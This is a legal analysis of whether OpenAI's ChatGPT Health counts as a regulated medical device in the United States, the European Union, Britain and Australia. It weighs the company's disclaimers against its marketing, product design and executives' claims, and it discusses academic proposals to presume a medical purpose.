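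The fourth step is the weak one. A general chatbot answers questions about coughs because it answers questions about almost everything, so the lack of a barrier shows only that OpenAI left that ability in place. Search engines don't stop people typing in their symptoms either. It is also unclear what barrier would satisfy Martin and Peile, because they count referral as a medical use, and even a chatbot that refused to name a cause for chest pain should still tell the user to call an ambulance.

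One FDA remark gives this case some support. When the agency last amended the regulation, it said that its review of a device may not always cover a software function that the maker has included but "locked out". The maker must get any required authorisation before unlocking it. This suggests that a working barrier can keep a function out of a product's intended use, though it doesn't follow that every function without a barrier is part of that use.

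Martin and Peile also say that OpenAI's marketing rules out symptom screening, but the disclaimer they quote mentions only diagnosis and treatment. This mistake makes their case look weaker than it is, because it is easier to argue that a company intends a use if the company hasn't disclaimed it.

Hannah van Kolfschooten, who researches digital health law at the University of Basel, bases her argument more on what OpenAI encourages people to do than on what it failed to prevent. Hart reported in *Giving your healthcare info to a chatbot is, unsurprisingly, a terrible idea* (The Verge, January 2026) that OpenAI had suggested using the product to interpret lab results, track health behaviour and reason through treatment decisions. Van Kolfschooten told Hart that one could reasonably argue that a product doing this falls under the American definition of a device.

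The January announcement supports van Kolfschooten's point about lab results, but it does not list treatment decisions among the product's uses. OpenAI came closer to that in July, when it said its newest model could help a user "consider the factors across options a doctor discussed", so her point is stronger now than when she made it.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Hart that the maker's stated intended use is "a key factor in the medical device classification". Companies that say their tools are not for medical use will therefore largely escape oversight, even when people use the tools medically. Gerke and Martin and Peile can all be right, because Gerke was describing how regulators tend to behave, while Martin and Peile were describing what the law allows regulators to do.

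### What counts as evidence of intent

Section 801.4 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling, or of their representatives. For ChatGPT Health, that means OpenAI and the people who speak for it. What users want from the product matters only as evidence of what OpenAI intends. "Objective" means that the FDA judges intent from what the company says and does, without needing to find out what anyone there privately had in mind.

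Evidence under the regulation includes the product's "design or composition" and the firm's own expressions, such as labels, advertisements, and oral or written statements. The FDA can also consider the circumstances of distribution, including whether the firm knows the product is "offered or used for a purpose for which it is neither labeled nor advertised". OpenAI's disclaimer is one of its expressions, so it counts as evidence, but it does not cancel the other evidence.

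Under the regulation, these things "may" show intent, and none has a fixed weight. The FDA explained when it amended the regulation in 2021 that one piece of evidence may be enough to decide a case, but other cases may need several pieces together (Federal Register, 2021).

Those amendments added the words about design. Some companies and trade groups asked the FDA to remove them, partly because they feared the words would discourage products with several uses. The agency refused, saying it had long considered design. One of its examples is a stent (a tube that holds a vessel open) sized for a different use from the one its maker claims. Another is a product name that implies an effect on a particular organ, such as "CardioCalm". The name "ChatGPT Health" doesn't refer to an organ or disease, so it is weak evidence.

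The stent is evidence because of what its maker chose to build, and OpenAI has made similar choices. It connected the chatbot to hospital records and let users get a lab result explained with one tap. It says it uses "dedicated training" to improve the models behind health conversations. It also worked with physicians to shape how urgently the model tells people to follow up with a clinician. These choices support Martin and Peile's conclusion better than the missing barriers do.

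OpenAI could reasonably defend the urgency advice by arguing that teaching a chatbot to send people with chest pain to hospital is a precaution that the law shouldn't penalise. The FDA applies similar reasoning to drug companies. It says that when a company sends doctors extra safety warnings about an unapproved use to reduce the risk to patients, it would not treat those warnings as evidence that the company intends that use. The argument is weaker for explaining lab results, because OpenAI offers that as a reason to use the product.

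### The clause on a firm's knowledge

OpenAI knows that people bring medical questions to ChatGPT. In January it reported that more than 230 million people a week asked about health and wellness, and in July it put the figure above 300 million. These totals don't separate requests for a diagnosis from questions about protein or sleep, but OpenAI could hardly claim not to know that some users describe symptoms and ask what is wrong.

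In March 2023, the law firm Mintz argued that even if a company knows its chatbot gives medical advice, the FDA cannot regulate the chatbot as a device unless the company somehow promotes or encourages that use. Mintz's *The AI Search Engine Doctor Is Always In* notes that the 2021 version of the regulation "generally exempts" simple knowledge that people use a product for an unapproved medical purpose.

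The exemption is narrower than Mintz's summary suggests. Under it, the FDA will not treat a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge", but only if the device is already "approved, cleared, granted marketing authorization, or exempted from premarket notification" and the people using or prescribing it for the new purpose are health care providers. ChatGPT Health has no authorisation, and its users are patients.

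Many simple devices are exempt from FDA review before they go on sale, but they are still devices. To rely on the words "exempted from premarket notification", OpenAI would therefore first have to concede that its product was a medical device for at least one purpose. Even then, its users would not be health care providers.

The FDA said in a Federal Register footnote that its position on knowledge does not apply to products "not already legally marketed as medical products". The agency's definition of products unapproved for any medical use also includes goods that firms sell for non-medical purposes, such as foods and cosmetics. A wellness chatbot would fall under this definition if it turned out to be a device.

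The clause's history explains why it is so narrow. Doctors may lawfully use most authorised products in ways the FDA has not reviewed, known as off-label use. Under the old text, a maker that knew of such a use had to provide adequate labelling for it. The FDA proposed to drop that requirement in 2015, then in 2017 issued a version that referred to the "totality of the evidence". Industry groups petitioned against that version, and the agency delayed it, then replaced it in 2021. Under the new clause, a doctor's off-label prescribing does not by itself create a new intended use for a company's product. This rests on the assumptions that the FDA has already dealt with the product for some purpose and that a professional is weighing the risks for each patient, neither of which is true of ChatGPT Health.

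The FDA may therefore use OpenAI's knowledge as evidence. The regulation does not say that knowledge alone is sufficient, and that would be an odd rule, because the maker of almost any popular product knows that some people use it medically. Mintz may have misdescribed the exemption, but it still makes a sensible wider point, that the law should attribute a medical use to a company only if the company has done something to encourage it.

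Even on that test, OpenAI is in a worse position now than in 2023. Mintz assumed that chatbot developers did not specifically train their models to answer medical questions accurately, but OpenAI now says it does. Mintz also wrote that the FDA would regulate a model trained on medical texts to interpret patient-specific data. ChatGPT Health is a general model with extra health training, so it falls between Mintz's two examples.

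### Intent that courts have inferred from circumstances

Courts have often refused to take a seller's disclaimer at face value. In *United States v. Storage Spaces* (1985), a federal appeals court held that imitation cocaine products labelled as incense and "not for drug use" were drugs, because "self-serving labels" could not hide the seller's real intent. In *United States v. Carlson* (2016), a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, had sold synthetic marijuana labelled "not for human consumption", knowing that customers bought it to get high. The trial judge told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude about the seller's intent from all the relevant information, and they convicted the defendants of distributing misbranded drugs.

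The seller in *United States v. Dessart* (2016) offered the active ingredients of Viagra and similar medicines on a website that said they were "for research only". The jury was told that it did not have to accept the seller's statements if other evidence conflicted with them.

Other decisions concern devices. In 1992 a court in Puerto Rico ruled on surgeons' gloves stored in a rodent-infested building. The manufacturer argued that it did not intend them for medical procedures, but its only customer, the federal government, bought them solely for medical use. The court held that the gloves were devices and that it was "not enough for the manufacturer to merely say" otherwise. A Utah court in 1989 looked at how people actually used a steriliser and found that it played an integral part in surgery. In a Nebraska case from 1966, the court held that some eye-treatment machines were devices because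 their owner admitted using them to treat eye problems, although he said he had not represented them as a cure for any particular condition.

These decisions establish that the disclaimer cannot protect OpenAI on its own. They are less helpful in deciding whether ChatGPT Health is a device, because most of them involved products with hardly any innocent use, such as synthetic marijuana sold as a room scent. People have many reasons to use ChatGPT Health other than diagnosis, and OpenAI's disclaimer might sincerely describe what the company wants the product to do.

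The FDA also selected these cases to support its own reading. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In a 2000 tobacco case, four dissenting justices wrote that the Act "does not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'", but the majority declined to decide the point. In 2024 the Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, so a judge would now decide independently how broadly to read "intended".

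*Action on Smoking and Health v. Harris* (1980), which the FDA cites, is less favourable to the agency than its use of the case suggests. The federal appeals court repeated that any relevant source can show intended use, but it upheld the FDA's refusal at the time to regulate cigarettes as drugs. It reasoned that consumers' use alone can establish the seller's intent only if they use the product almost exclusively for the purpose in question. ChatGPT as a whole would never meet that standard, but the function that explains lab results might, since it has no non-medical use. The answer could therefore depend on whether a court looks at the chatbot or at the function. No American court has yet decided this for a general chatbot.

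### What OpenAI has said in public

OpenAI's knowledge of medical use and the lack of barriers to it are doubtful evidence on their own, so the case depends largely on the company's statements. The FDA can rely on these even if they are true. Companies have argued that this violates their freedom of speech, but several courts, including a federal appeals court in the e-cigarette case *Nicopure Labs v. FDA* (2019), have rejected the argument, treating the statements as evidence of what a product is for.

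The table rates OpenAI's main statements by how strongly they suggest that the company intends ChatGPT Health for medical use. The ratings are a judgement, because the regulation has no scale.

| Date | Statement by OpenAI or its executives | Which way it points | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT is usually a better diagnostician than most doctors | Device | Weak |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 is the company's best model yet on a test of health answers | Device | Weak |
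| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 does not replace medical professionals | Not a device | Weak |
| 7 January 2026 | ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment | Not a device | Strong |
| 7 January 2026 | It helps people understand recent test results | Device | Moderate to strong |
| 7 January 2026 | It helps with appointments, diet, exercise and insurance | Mostly not a device | Moderate |
| 7 January 2026 | Its model is evaluated against clinical standards | Device | Moderate |
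| 18 June 2026 | A new model is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care | Device | Moderate |
| 23 July 2026 | The newest model can help users consider options a doctor discussed | Device | Moderate |
| July 2026, press briefing | ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment | Not a device | Strong |
| July 2026, press briefing | The latest models correctly recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time | Device | Strong |

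The disclaimer deserves its high rating because OpenAI has repeated it since January and a reader looking for a direct statement of purpose would find it first.

The most striking remark on the other side, from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is probably the least useful to the FDA. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he called ChatGPT "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world", most of the time. In the same answer, quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman won't trust ChatGPT with his "medical fate"*, he said he did not want to trust his medical fate to ChatGPT with "no human doctor in the loop". According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he also said that people will still need medical care, "and I want to talk to a human". The regulation covers oral statements by a company's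 representatives, so the FDA could cite the remark. But Altman was talking to bankers about the general chatbot, almost six months before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. Saying that a product can diagnose is also different from offering it for diagnosis.

The GPT-5 launch two weeks later was closer to marketing. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI's Sam Altman touts benefit of GPT-5 for healthcare* reported that Altman called health one of the top reasons people used ChatGPT and said it "empowers you to be more in control of your healthcare journey". He invited a cancer patient and her husband on stage to describe how the chatbot had helped her understand her diagnosis. OpenAI called the model an "active thought partner", according to Mashable's *ChatGPT 5 offers faster health advice* (2025), but also stressed that it was not meant to replace medical professionals, according to Becker's Hospital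 Review's *OpenAI releases new model with health focus*. The launch shows that OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT for health. But the patient already had her diagnosis, and helping someone understand a diagnosis is mostly education.

OpenAI executives have described other purposes that make the disclaimer harder to accept. Fidji Simo, then head of applications, said ChatGPT Health was meant to address problems with access to healthcare and continuity of care, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a 'Dedicated Space' for Medical Questions*. Ashley Alexander, the company's vice president for health products, made a similar point about access in July. If OpenAI offers the product partly to people who struggle to see a doctor, some of them will have no medical care for it to support. This is only weak evidence of intent, because someone without a doctor can still use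 it to prepare for an appointment they hope to get.

OpenAI's July announcement also includes a testimonial from a customer, Blake, a technical program manager with "multiple overlapping issues". He says ChatGPT connected the pieces of his medical history into a timeline and helped him see "the bigger pattern" behind his diagnoses, scans and surgery notes. The FDA is likely to treat a testimonial in a company's advertising as a claim by the company. This one describes organising existing diagnoses, though the word "pattern" may imply some analysis.

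OpenAI cites HealthBench, the test in the GPT-5 announcement, in nearly everything it says about health. The test consists of realistic health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for scoring the model's answers. In January, OpenAI said it uses HealthBench to evaluate the model behind ChatGPT Health "against clinical standards". In July, the company reported that every GPT-5.6 model had beaten GPT-5.5 on a harder version, HealthBench Professional. When OpenAI advertises a high score, it is mainly claiming that the answers are good, and the publisher of a medical encyclopedia could claim the same about its articles. But the criteria also reward "appropriate escalation of care", meaning that the model should recognise when someone needs a clinician and how soon. A company that trains and advertises a product on that basis intends it to advise people on whether and when to see a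 clinician.

Alexander made the strongest claim at the July briefing. According to Fierce Healthcare, she said the latest GPT-5 models correctly told people to seek immediate emergency care "greater than 99% of the time when it should", and avoided sending people there unnecessarily 99% of the time. Makers of diagnostic tests report the same two measures, sensitivity (the share of real cases a test catches) and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears). Alexander was the executive responsible for the product, and she was speaking at its launch about a specific medical judgement.

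She made the claim while answering a question about a lawsuit and repeated the disclaimer in the same answer, so OpenAI could present the figures as reassurance about safety. That would soften the claim but not remove it, because people who hear that a chatbot is right about emergencies 99% of the time are likely to ask it whether they are having one.

Together, these statements leave little doubt that OpenAI intends people to use ChatGPT Health to understand their test results, and make it likely that OpenAI also intends it to advise them on when to seek care. The open legal question is whether those tasks amount to diagnosing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Explaining what a test measures does not, but telling someone what an abnormal result means for her own health, or judging whether her symptoms are an emergency, probably does. Martin and Peile's main example is identifying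 the cause of a lingering cough, but there is weaker evidence that OpenAI intends the chatbot to do this. They have a good case that at least one function is a device, though the interpretation of lab results supports it better than their main example.

### Why the FDA may still take no action

Even if the FDA agreed that ChatGPT Health is a device, it would not have to act. The agency considers a product's risk when deciding whether to enforce the rules, and it already chooses not to enforce them against some software that it acknowledges may be a device, including simple symptom checkers. It could treat ChatGPT Health the same way, or decide that its inspectors and lawyers have more urgent work. It can also drop a matter without deciding whether the product was a device, as the closing of the WHOOP case shows.

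Martin and Peile's claim that the FDA should be obliged to act is therefore a proposal for how the agency ought to behave. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the courts to make the FDA act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Patients cannot enforce the device rules themselves, because Congress left enforcement to the government, but they can sue OpenAI on other grounds.

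A warning letter would also raise the question of what OpenAI would have to prove to get permission, which the FDA is not ready to answer. The FDA said its August discussion paper on generative AI did not change policy or address whether the agency's existing legal powers covered the approaches it discussed. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent hundreds of comments. The agency has reason to read them before choosing a test case as large as ChatGPT.

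The FDA's inaction is not a ruling that ChatGPT Health falls outside the definition. Under the regulation, a product's intended uses may change after it goes on sale, so each new feature or launch event can add to the evidence of intended use. If a future commissioner took a stricter view, the agency could rely on everything OpenAI had said in the meantime, including Alexander's 99% figure.

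## The case that a maker's stated purpose is the wrong test, argued from Europe

Both sides of the American argument accept that ChatGPT Health is a medical device only if OpenAI intends it for a medical purpose, but they disagree about how to prove that intent. Some European scholars think lawmakers chose the wrong test. If a company's description of its product decides which safety rules apply, the company can avoid the rules by changing the description, even though bad advice about chest pain does the same harm however the product is described.

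*Emerging shadow health systems* (van Kolfschooten and Petročnik, 2026) makes this argument most fully. Van Kolfschooten is the Basel researcher who said in January that the product could meet the American definition of a device, and Petročnik studies law and technology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. They use "shadow health systems" to mean private services that do part of a health system's work, such as steering people towards or away from a doctor, without the safeguards that apply to healthcare. They exclude most telemedicine because it operates inside the regulated system.

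### What the authors fear

Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik are more concerned about the effect on a population than about any single wrong answer. A chatbot that makes mild symptoms sound serious sends more people to crowded surgeries and emergency departments, while one that underestimates serious symptoms delays care for people who need it. Both errors can happen at once, so the number of visits might hardly change even though the wrong people were making them.

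They also expect chatbots to compete with doctors for patients' trust. Personal, confident-sounding answers may feel like clinical advice even when the company says they are not, and a patient may arrive at an appointment already expecting a particular treatment. People who cannot easily judge the quality of the advice must do so in place of trained professionals.

Their last concern is inequality. A good doctor may catch the chatbot's mistakes if a patient uses it before an appointment, but someone without a good doctor may use it as a replacement, with nobody to catch them. This is the most persuasive of the four points because it assumes only that the chatbot sometimes errs, not that it is worse than other sources of advice. Their account is, in their words, a "conceptual reflection", and they say that researchers still need to measure the real effects. They also accept that these tools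 can help people who struggle to get care.

Their legal complaint is that two products can do the same thing and face different duties because their makers describe them differently. How far this is true depends on the European definition of a medical device and how the courts have interpreted it.

### How European law defines a device

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Devices Regulation, covers software that its manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose, including diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting, treating or alleviating disease, and giving a prognosis. The American definition does not list monitoring, prediction or prognosis, so OpenAI's disclaimer of diagnosis and treatment leaves more of the European purposes unaddressed. Monitoring matters most here, because ChatGPT may send updates about trends in a user's Apple Health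 data.

The Regulation defines "intended purpose" as the use described in the manufacturer's label, instructions, "promotional or sales materials or statements", and clinical evaluation, which is the maker's file of evidence that the device works. Unlike the American regulation, the definition does not mention a product's design or what its maker knows about customers' behaviour. But it covers all of the maker's advertising, so a disclaimer does not cancel a medical claim made elsewhere.

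According to the Regulation's preamble, software intended for lifestyle and well-being is not a device, and neither is general-purpose software, even when people use it in a healthcare setting. OpenAI could rely on both exclusions, though explaining a blood test fits the lifestyle exclusion no better than it fits the American wellness rules.

### What the Court of Justice has decided

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, first tied device status to a medical purpose in the *Brain Products* case of 2012. BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold a system called ActiveTwo that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers used it to study cognition. According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012), the Court held that a product can match the wording of the definition of a medical device and still fall outside the law if its manufacturer does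 not intend a medical use.

William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices* reports that the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had suggested a limit to this. He thought that a product that is solely medical by nature must count as a device even if its maker doesn't call it one. He added that objective factors alone could not determine whether a product is a device. ChatGPT as a whole would never count as solely medical, but a function that explains pathology reports might.

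The main ruling on software came five years later. France had ordered makers of prescribing software to get a national certificate. Snitem, a trade association, and Philips France objected that some of this software was already a medical device under EU law, so France could not add another requirement. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), usually called *Snitem*, held that software is a device if it checks a patient's data against the drugs a doctor is considering to find dangerous interactions or excessive doses, even if the software does not itself act on the body.

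The judges repeated that use in a medical setting is not enough to make software a medical device and that the purpose "defined by the manufacturer" must be "specifically medical". They excluded software that only stores or transmits data. They also cited European Commission guidelines that exclude a simple search of a digital library but include software that compares a patient's data with reference values to produce information about that patient. ChatGPT Health makes this kind of comparison when it tells a user what her cholesterol result means for her. If a product has several modules, only those that meet the definition need the CE mark, a maker's declaration that its product meets EU rules.

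The companies in *Snitem* wanted device status because it would free them from the French certificate. Nobody was denying a medical purpose, so the case did not test a disclaimer.

The Court returned to the subject on 2 July 2026, eight days after van Kolfschooten and Petročnik published their article. A German company, Diagramm Halbach, had sold blank wristbands on which hospitals could print patients' names. The manufacturer's brochure talked about medication errors and said the bands helped staff give the right drug to the right patient. The judges held that the wristbands were not devices. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) describes two conditions that a product must now meet:

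- The manufacturer's information about how to use the product must show a medical purpose. General remarks about patient safety do not count.
- The product must objectively be able to perform a medical function. A wristband only identifies someone, as a name badge would.

Lawyers disagree slightly about how this affects a company that does not state a medical purpose. Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools?* (2026) says the second condition stops manufacturers from escaping the rules by not mentioning medicine. Osborne Clarke likewise warns that a product that meets the definition stays within the Regulation even if its maker deletes the medical language. But if a product must meet both conditions, a medical function cannot make up for a missing medical purpose. The wristbands had no medical function, so the judges did not have to decide what happens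 when a product has one and its maker denies it.

The ruling may still hurt OpenAI's case, because the Court reads a manufacturer's information as the person receiving it would. A customer who reads that ChatGPT Health helps people understand recent test results would take that to be the product's purpose. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* advises companies with AI products to check each feature separately, and says a tool is more likely to be a device if it calculates risks, ranks possible diagnoses or recommends treatment.

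### Rule 11 and the AI Act

If the product were a device, the next question would be how strictly to regulate it. Rule 11, in an annex to the Medical Devices Regulation, sets the risk class of software according to the harm that a wrong decision could do:

| What the software is for | Risk class |
|---|---|
| Informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, where a decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery | IIb |
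| The same, where a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitoring the body's processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs where a change could mean immediate danger |
| Anything else | I |

Makers can certify most Class I software themselves. From Class IIa upwards, they need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices. Explaining a cholesterol result would probably put ChatGPT Health in Class IIa. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital could put it in IIb or III. Where several classes are possible, the strictest applies.

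Infermedica has accepted these duties for a similar task. Its software asks about symptoms and suggests how urgently to seek care, and has a European Class IIb certificate. *An AI health assistant Australians can trust* describes a plan by Healthdirect, the Australian health-advice service, to combine this software for triage with ChatGPT for conversation. In ChatGPT Health, one uncertified model does both. This is close to the mismatch van Kolfschooten and Petročnik complain about. The certificate shows that Infermedica met European requirements, but not that its advice is better than ChatGPT's.

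Device status also matters under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment, as most software that informs medical decisions does under Rule 11. Its maker must meet extra requirements on data quality, bias, risk management and documentation. These were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The European Commission (2025) has also proposed moving medical devices to another list in the Act, under which most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

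A chatbot that is not a device normally avoids all of this. OpenAI would still have to follow the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which started to apply in August 2025, and tell people they are talking to an AI. The Act also bans some manipulative systems. As van Kolfschooten and Petročnik point out, none of these rules requires a company to show that its health advice is clinically sound. The decision about intended purpose therefore determines whether two sets of safety rules apply.

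### Britain and Australia

Within months of ChatGPT's release, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). It says that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model "developed for, or adapted, modified or directed toward specifically medical purposes" probably is one. ChatGPT Health, with its health training and its Health tab, looks much more like the second kind, though the MHRA has not ruled on it.

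In July 2026 the MHRA addressed disclaimers in guidance on software that listens to consultations and writes notes for doctors. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) says that a general statement such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not keep a product outside the rules if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. In one example, a note-taking tool has an "insights" button that suggests diagnoses. Its maker says the tool only summarises conversations, and an on-screen warning says the insights are "not intended to replace traditional methods of diagnosis or treatment". The MHRA would still treat the tool as a device. The warning closely resembles OpenAI's promise to support medical care without replacing it.

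The guidance is about tools for professionals, but the definition of intended purpose it explains applies to all ordinary devices in Great Britain. Under the guidance, misuse by customers and unintended answers do not in themselves give a product a new purpose, which favours OpenAI, but the MHRA expects makers to design against foreseeable misuse and to consider what a reasonable user would expect. According to the NHS's *Writing an intended purpose statement for software medical devices*, the MHRA reads the elements of a purpose statement "as broadly as possible".

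Participants at an MHRA workshop in February 2026 discussed a British case similar to ChatGPT Health. Numan, an online healthcare company, offers an AI health coach as a wellness tool and wanted to add personal explanations of blood test results. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants thought the coach might become a device once it interpreted a person's own medical data in order to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They found simple disclaimers inadequate and wanted a product's status to depend on its actual functions and risks. They found it harder to agree on where explanation ends, and wondered whether telling someone she is anaemic differs from telling her she has low iron. The report records the discussion and does not set MHRA policy.

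Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) also starts with the maker's intended purpose, but it considers how people actually use the product too. In one TGA example, a developer releases a chatbot for general information and later discovers that people are getting diagnoses and treatment plans from it. The developer must then either stop the chatbot from giving health advice or withdraw it and apply for approval. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT medical questions, yet the chatbot remains available in Australia and still answers them, which suggests that the TGA enforces a much looser standard than the one in its example.

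Australia's TGA has not said whether ChatGPT Health is a device. After the January announcement, it told Information Age only that it monitors the market for products that may meet the definition and may ask their owners for more information. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools are here to stay* calls the product's status there unclear. The TGA's *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (2026) lists well-being software among the products the agency does not regulate, so OpenAI could make the same wellness argument in Australia as in the United States. But Williams, Teague and colleagues warn in *Healthcare software* (2026) that a tool presented as general information may still be a device if its documents and marketing show a clinical purpose. They also note that the agency has made medical software an enforcement priority for 2026 and 2027.

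The four systems differ most when a label says one thing and the product does another:

| Place | The label denies a medical purpose, but the functions suggest one | The maker learns that people use the product medically |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The FDA may give the design and other claims more weight than the disclaimer | This can be evidence of intent, with no fixed weight |
| European Union | The maker's information must show a medical purpose and the product must have a medical function; the Court has not ruled on a disclaimer that the functions contradict | The definition does not mention it |
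| Great Britain | The disclaimer fails if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere | Misuse alone creates no new purpose, but makers should design against it |
| Australia | Documents and marketing can show a clinical purpose despite a "general information" label | The maker must block the use, or stop supply and seek approval |

A company can't be sure of escaping device law in any of these places with one carefully worded statement of purpose. It would also have to keep medical claims out of its advertising, product names and menus, which is difficult for a company that wants to sell help with lab results. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik's criticism applies better to the ordinary version of ChatGPT. OpenAI can attract people with symptoms without saying anything about medicine, and outside Australia no regulator has published a position under which their questions alone would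 make the chatbot a device.

### Why Europe does not have the product

OpenAI's January announcement did not say why it excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik infer that the company expected trouble with regulators over the uncertain line between medical and consumer products. Information Age gave a different reason, "stricter privacy regulations", in a sentence attributed to OpenAI, but it is unclear whether the company gave that reason or the reporter added it.

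Privacy law is at least as likely an explanation as device law. European law gives health data special protection, and OpenAI would need users' explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process their records. The company has also held back products with no medical purpose from the same countries, including the April 2025 upgrade to ChatGPT's memory. It may have had both kinds of law in mind, or wanted to start somewhere easier.

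Europeans still cannot use the product, but since the American launch in July, most of the world has been unable to use it either. Their exclusion is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's view of European device law than it seemed in January.

### A presumption in place of a label

Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik want the Commission to say that software which processes "clinical-grade health data" and gives personalised health guidance is presumed to have a medical purpose unless the maker shows otherwise. This would shift the burden of proof from the regulator to OpenAI, which would have to show that ChatGPT Health is not a medical device. They do not want to ban health chatbots.

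They suggest two other routes that could work without proof of a medical purpose. One is Annex XVI of the Medical Devices Regulation, which lists products that must follow device rules although they have no medical purpose. It includes coloured contact lenses and dermal fillers, because a badly made lens can damage an eye whether or not it corrects anyone's sight. The rules for these products depend on common technical specifications, so the Commission would first have to write some for chatbots. This is the better precedent for the argument, since legislators have already accepted that a product's risk can matter more than its purpose.

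The other route is to add health chatbots to the AI Act's own list of high-risk uses. This would avoid the device definition, but a system's purpose under the Act also depends largely on what its provider says, so a provider could try the same disclaimer again. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Digital Health Mid-year Review 2026* (2026) lists exclusions based on intended purpose among the main subjects of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI.

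The paper also proposes three changes outside device law. Standard-setters would write safety standards for health chatbots under the EU's product safety rules. Consumer law would treat it as misleading to make personal health answers seem clinically reliable without evidence that they are. Companies would need separate, explicit consent before training AI on health data. That last proposal became more relevant in November, when OpenAI loosened its policy on such training.

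### The reply

Before selling a product, a company needs to know whether the device rules apply, because most of the work they require comes before the sale. At that stage it knows what it intends the product to do but can't know how millions of customers will use it. A notified body also needs a stated purpose to test against. It can check whether software detects an irregular heartbeat as well as its maker says, but it can't measure performance if the purpose is "whatever people ask it". A chatbot's functions can also be hard to predict. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* found that products built on language models can change significantly through the model's behaviour alone.

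A test based purely on use would also cover far too much, from search engines to library books. The same concern influenced the *Brain Products* case, where the Advocate General feared that companies could not sell equipment designed for research if the definition did not require a medical purpose. Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole* welcomed the outcome because confusion over the definition had led to toothbrushes and false nails being treated as devices.

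This is a good objection to a test based purely on use, but van Kolfschooten and Petročnik propose a narrower test. Their presumption depends on whether software takes in clinical data and whether it gives personal guidance, both of which a company chooses before launch. OpenAI knew both about ChatGPT Health. An ordinary search engine would fall outside the presumption, as it probably falls outside device regulation now. Bird & Bird's *AI as a medical device* similarly distinguishes, under British law, a tool that analyses a user's information over time to advise on preventing specific conditions, which may be a device, from one that filters general information as a search engine does.

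The presumption is difficult to apply to general chatbots. A user can upload a photo of a lab report to ChatGPT without connecting any records, and the chatbot will explain it. If the presumption covers that use, it covers nearly every general chatbot. If it doesn't, OpenAI could avoid it by removing the connection to hospital records and leaving people to paste in their results. They would get similar advice, though possibly worse because it would be based on less of their medical history.

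Participants at the MHRA workshop also noted that a regulated health app that refuses questions outside its approved purpose may lose users to a general chatbot that answers everything. They recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would protect the regulated apps but take away the free explanations that people without a doctor may depend on.

The proposal also leaves open how a company could rebut the presumption. If a disclaimer were enough, little would change. If OpenAI had to show that people do not use the product for medical decisions, the test would depend on actual use after all, and the company could not gather that evidence until after launch.

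## What people use it for, and whether the disclaimer changes that

In their case against OpenAI, Martin and Peile assume that people will ask ChatGPT Health what is causing a cough. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik fear that some will do so instead of seeing a doctor. Surveys support Martin and Peile's assumption for chatbots in general, finding that about a quarter of American adults use one to work out what is causing their symptoms. Far fewer say that a chatbot's advice kept them from seeing a doctor. OpenAI has published no comparable figures for ChatGPT Health, and the surveys all predate its July launch.

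The FDA cited how people used WHOOP's product as proof that the company's disclaimers did not work. To make the same argument against OpenAI, the agency would need to know what people do with ChatGPT Health after OpenAI has told them it is not for diagnosis.

### What OpenAI counts as a health question

OpenAI says that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT questions about "health and wellness" in January, and that over 300 million a week asked "health-related questions" in July. Both totals are for ChatGPT worldwide, not ChatGPT Health. The January figure comes from OpenAI's own analysis of conversations with identifying details removed.

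OpenAI gives examples of these questions but doesn't define them. In July it listed understanding a lab result, preparing for an appointment, making sense of what a doctor said and building a healthier routine, and in June it had also included insurance and working out what to ask next. A question about building an exercise habit therefore counts, and presumably so does one about chest pain, although none of the examples is about symptoms. The growth is also hard to interpret. OpenAI was still giving the January figure on 18 June, five weeks before it announced 300 million, probably because it hadn't updated the number.

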